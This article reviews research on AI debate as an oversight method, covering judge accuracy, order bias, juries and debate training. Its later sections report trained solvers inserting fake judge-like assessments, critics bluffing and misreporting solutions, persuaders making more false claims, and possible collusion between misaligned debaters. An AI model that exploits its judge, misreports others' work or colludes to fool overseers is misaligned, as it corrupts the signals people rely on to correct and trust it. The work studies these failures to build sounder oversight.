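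The judges may have changed their minds in the right direction because Claude argued less convincingly for falsehoods. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found some support for this. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their own view.

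However, the judge may have shared that view. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. Some of the questions were also one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. A model arguing for honesty would probably win that debate whatever it believed. The experiment also couldn't measure judge accuracy, because the questions had no agreed answers.

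Models won more debates when they argued for their own view, but when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model in isolation, it rated those against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest this may be because lying takes more effort and can lead people to make more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether the same applies to AI. If the pattern holds on factual questions, a judge who scored debates for clarity and use of evidence might favour the side that neither debater believed.

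Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them. The models often switched to the judge's side. If both debaters can choose their answers, the judge could therefore hear two arguments for what she already thinks.

### AI judges on the same questions

An AI judge is much cheaper than a person, and developers would need one to judge millions of training debates. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues gave eight models the same science debates that people had read. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

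| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | −9.6 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little and the false side had many chances to mislead them. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

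To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its mistake might have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

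The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability, and the three small models too weak. But people presumably knew less about these subjects than any of the models, and they still improved. People and language models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

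None of these experiments used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon as debaters or judges. Newer debaters might explain the truth more clearly or defend falsehoods more skilfully, so the 16-point gain for human judges may not hold with them.

### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Some AI judges' verdicts depend on the order of the arguments. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can read the first speaker's argument before replying, and also has the last word. In 2025, Carro and colleagues had each pair of models hold 290 sequential debates. An impartial judge would have given the second speaker about half the wins, but in five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

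Simultaneous debate is meant to prevent this by having both debaters write each turn without seeing the other's. But the judge still reads one argument before the other. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Gemma judged correctly 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Both models therefore chose whichever side came first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference for either position.

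Much of the small models' loss of accuracy came from debates in which the correct side appeared second. When the correct side appeared first, Llama improved on its original answers. A developer can easily detect this bias by showing the judge each simultaneous debate in both orders, and can then discard verdicts that change. This wouldn't work for sequential debates, because the second speaker's reply would make no sense if it came first.

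### Several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested using several jurors, which helps only if their mistakes differ. To test this, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three after the experiment, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest for any method they tried with people.

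The gain from voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three people each have a 58.6% chance of being right and make mistakes independently, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members started with the correct general belief, but in only 41.7% of the groups where most started with the wrong one.

Discussion didn't help the human judges. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

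Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the right belief and others the wrong one, had to reach agreement. The drop was mostly in panels whose majority had started with the right belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. Voting without discussion did better than forced agreement but didn't significantly improve on the panels' answers before the debate.

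In panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Correct minorities of Claude judges gave in more often than mistaken ones (25.8% versus 17.7% of the time in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may have been more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference was not statistically significant in panels of three, and the judges with the wrong belief may just have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

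Panels that mixed five different models benefited from discussion. With seven judges, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers had also given the judges in the mixed panels different personas, with attributes such as religion and political affiliation, so either the models or the personas could explain the gain. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

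## What do AI debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning?

When a developer trains AI debaters to win, each verdict shapes how they argue next time. They may learn to find real errors and present good evidence. They may also learn *judge exploitation*, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of through correctness. (Papers also call it judge hacking, and use *reward hacking* for the wider problem of earning a reward without doing the task properly.)

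### How a verdict becomes pressure

The simplest way to make a debater more persuasive is to choose among its drafts. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n versions of a speech, a scoring model estimates which one the judge would like best, and only that version enters the debate. The model itself doesn't change, but selection can make a rare trick common. If a share p of the drafts contain a trick that the judge always falls for, the trick appears in the debate with probability

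1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of drafts contain the trick, a debater who writes one draft uses it 5% of the time, and a debater who chooses from 16 drafts uses it 56% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a decisive and accurate quotation that appears in 5% of drafts.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The model writes a batch of speeches, and the training algorithm then makes the ones that did better than average with the judge more likely. The adjusted model writes the next batch, so a habit that began in one draft in a thousand can spread to nearly all of them, and from one question to another. Selection, by contrast, starts afresh on each question and can only pick from what the model already writes.

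Neither method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. When one model argues both sides, making it more persuasive improves the judge's accuracy only if this helps the correct side more than the incorrect one.

### Early results with hidden stories

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether selecting for more persuasive debaters makes a judge more or less accurate. The debaters argued about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each one chose from and whether it revised them, then rated the debaters in a tournament. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a bigger advantage when they defended the correct answer. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, the AI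 judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered directly. The trend linking persuasiveness to accuracy comes from the AI judges.

The researchers had taken steps to protect the judge. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. Speeches were limited to 150 words because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Each AI judge also read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped the second time.

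In this experiment, the quotations mattered most for accuracy. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story that fitted it. It was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, moved from selection to training, again with hidden stories. At each turn, a small Llama 3 model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge ended up in the model's answer, r₁ after the first speech and r₂ after the second. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

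1 / (1 + e^−7(r₁ − r₂))

If the judge was 70% confident after the first speech and 50% after the second, the target was 80%. Larger differences in the judge's confidence therefore had a stronger effect on the model's training.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. That gain in accuracy is modest, but an earlier attempt to train debaters, by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023, found no significant gain. The trained model also quoted almost twice as many words in its speeches.

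The trained debaters do not seem to have learned much about refutation, or at least the judge did not benefit from it. Judges were as accurate after debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, as after debates with two. They were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy, which has no replies. The debaters apparently became more useful by supplying more of the evidence that the judge lacked. This would help less when the judge already has the evidence.

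### What persuaders learn without an opponent

Both research teams also made lone consultants more persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate as the consultants improved, because selection helped the consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

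Arnesen and colleagues found that training made their consultant win more often without making the judge more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first. The consultant may also have learned what worked on one particular judge. When GPT-4o judged the same models, it agreed almost perfectly with the original judge on how often each debater won (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

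*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on unopposed persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given opinion. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's view. The persuading model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest score.

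For the Llama models in the study, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of their factual claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. A simple instruction to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, but it reduced accuracy more. Under this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

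The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was correlated with the number of claims, and after controlling for that number, the researchers found no sign that false ones helped. They estimate that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible makes 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

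A persuader can produce more false claims even if they don't help it win, as long as it is rewarded for saying more and not penalized when some of it is wrong. An opponent could create that penalty by exposing false claims.

### Adding a critic

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, tested whether a critic has this effect. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, for a total of more than 50,000 texts per problem at a cost of about $500. These drafts let the researchers vary how hard they selected the solutions, the critiques or the rebuttals, and see what happened to each.

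On ten programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weaker judge liked best, with no critic, raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. When the judge also saw a critique, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval no longer lowered accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

Ten problems is a very small sample, and the group's other results were mixed. The full analysis covered 28 problems of three kinds. On visual puzzles, selecting for a single judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a judge can be reliable enough without a critic. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

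Arcadia's researchers also found no clear benefit from selecting the strongest critiques, as an adversarial game would. An ordinary critique did about as well, although the samples were too small to detect a slight improvement. If that held in general, developers could prompt a critic without training it. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that stayed fixed during reinforcement learning worked no better than no critic. The two findings could both be right, because choosing from 20 drafts gives a solver much less chance to discover a fixed critic's blind spots than a long training run does.

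### Training the solver and critic together

Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 experiment is the strongest evidence so far that debate training can work. They trained a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of a set of problems held back for testing. The solver started slightly below this score and soon exceeded it.

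The researchers compared three sources of reward: an answer key, a judge who read only the solution, and a judge who also read a critique. Training with the answer key approximates the best result possible if every verdict were right. When a judge gave the reward, the researchers used the key only to measure results.

They tracked how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

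MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth.

Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.52. After the solver learns to please this judge, the judge accepts 68 of the 70 right solutions and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's approval rate rises from 70% to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as judge exploitation.

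That is what happened without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy fell too after an early peak. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly but then levelled off instead of dropping. The highest accuracies on the test problems were as follows:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
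| Answer key | 77.3% |

Compared with the lone judge, the answer key gave a gain of 4.7 percentage points and the critic gave a gain of 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7). This percentage is imprecise because it relies on a single training run with the answer key. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

The small difference in peak accuracy matters less than what happened afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. With the lone judge, training for too long undid much of the progress. Accuracy held steadier in the debate runs, but they used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the stability could come from slower learning. However, when the researchers matched solvers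 and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy stayed level well beyond that point.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent, apparently so that the judge would mistake them for an assessment. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

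In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore the instruction with either kind of judge, because solving the problems was an easier way to win. They call this test relatively mild, and an aim a model acquired in earlier training might be harder to override than a sentence in a prompt.

### Why exploitation spreads so easily

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Solvers who learned from the answer key did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones. Solvers who learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward between practised and new problems, because whatever convinced the judge on one problem tended to convince it on the next. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

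This supports the worry that a confident tone, unlike knowledge of a particular subject, helps a debater in every debate. It also means that a few exploitable questions in a training set could do a lot of damage. The researchers also tried to protect the judge by showing it two solutions to compare, or by having the solver write in short numbered steps, but both methods did worse than the judge alone.

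Rebuttals helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped this judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly exploited the judge. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further, leaving the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. Rebuttals brought no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit without training.

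### The critic learns to exploit the judge as well

The same study gives reasons for caution. The critic that won almost every problem unfairly, by writing at length, also made the solver's accuracy collapse, according to the team's post by Kenton and colleagues. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn nearly the same reward, and the solver has little to learn from.

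The team restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Carro and colleagues call preventing this an open challenge. In theory, a debater who can steer towards a judge's systematic errors can win with a false answer every time.

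Word limits didn't make the critic honest. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems and to insist emphatically that a flaw was fatal. With the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, often by misreporting what the solver had written. One version of its instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

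The team argues in its post that this matters less than it seems. After training, a developer would discard the critic and use only the solver's first answer. The critic's job is to attack as hard as possible, like a lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. This can work as long as attacks defeat wrong solutions more often than right ones. If right solutions survive 40% of the time and wrong ones 10%, the solver still gains by being right.

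However, the critic and the solver are the same model. The team wants accurate verdicts mainly because a model rewarded for cheating in training may come to cheat more generally. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic might also bluff in other roles, and keeping only its answers as a solver would not prevent that.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They think the difficulty of the problems explains the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the experimenters had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). A critic that can already do this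 has little left to learn about finding real errors, and may improve mainly by misleading the judge.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the two experiments also differed in their models and training methods. Hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic exploited the judge on hard problems until the researchers limited its words.

### What the word limits cost

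A critic with 150 words can say that the third line divides by zero, but it may not be able to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a judge who needs the background first. The limits that keep the critic from overwhelming the judge can also keep the judge from learning about a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues would like to replace these limits with something less restrictive.

More words might not be enough, though. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the critic a fixed set of solutions and used the answer key to reward it. The critic learned to say reasonably well whether each solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts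 too erratic for the critic to learn from.

This is a serious problem for debate, which is supposed to pass knowledge from strong models to weak judges. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before a system is used, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers who train their debaters would have to keep repeating the second check, since a critic can learn to make claims that a judge accepts without verifying.

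### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues want to use debate to train models on what they call fuzzy tasks, such as writing maintainable code or doing open-ended research. Developers don't need debate for mathematics, because they can train models using the correct answers. People would design the debate's rules and audit the results.

There are good reasons to doubt that the results will carry over to research proposals. A judge can redo the calculations in a mathematical solution, but a research proposal offers much less to check, so the judge may find it harder to tell a valid objection from one that only sounds valid. Exploitation would also be harder to notice. In the mathematics experiment, the lone judge's rewards rose steadily while accuracy fell, and without an answer key the run would have looked like a success.

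Debate may suit some fuzzy tasks better than it suits mathematics. In this experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still reach the right number. Even a judge who accepted the critic's objection might therefore have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. If the task is to summarise a report, a false sentence is enough to make the summary faulty, and the judge only has to compare that sentence with the report. The critic could quote the relevant passage and a program could verify the quotation, as in the experiments with hidden stories. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence of this kind. But quoting a single passage can't settle a question such as whether a line of research is promising.

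To measure progress on fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges make. When two judges agree about which debater is better, as they did in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, that debater may be giving better evidence or exploiting a weakness the judges share.

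Developers could also mix some checkable questions in with the fuzzy ones and track the judge's accuracy on the checkable ones. Because tricks spread easily between questions, a general habit such as imitating the judge would probably show up there, but appeals to a judge's political loyalties, for example, probably would not, since they don't help with a problem about prime numbers.

Debate training also assumes that both players are trying to win. The team acknowledges that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and proposes starting with models that don't yet do so. None of these experiments started with models known to be colluding or hiding their abilities, so they offer little evidence about what would happen with such models.
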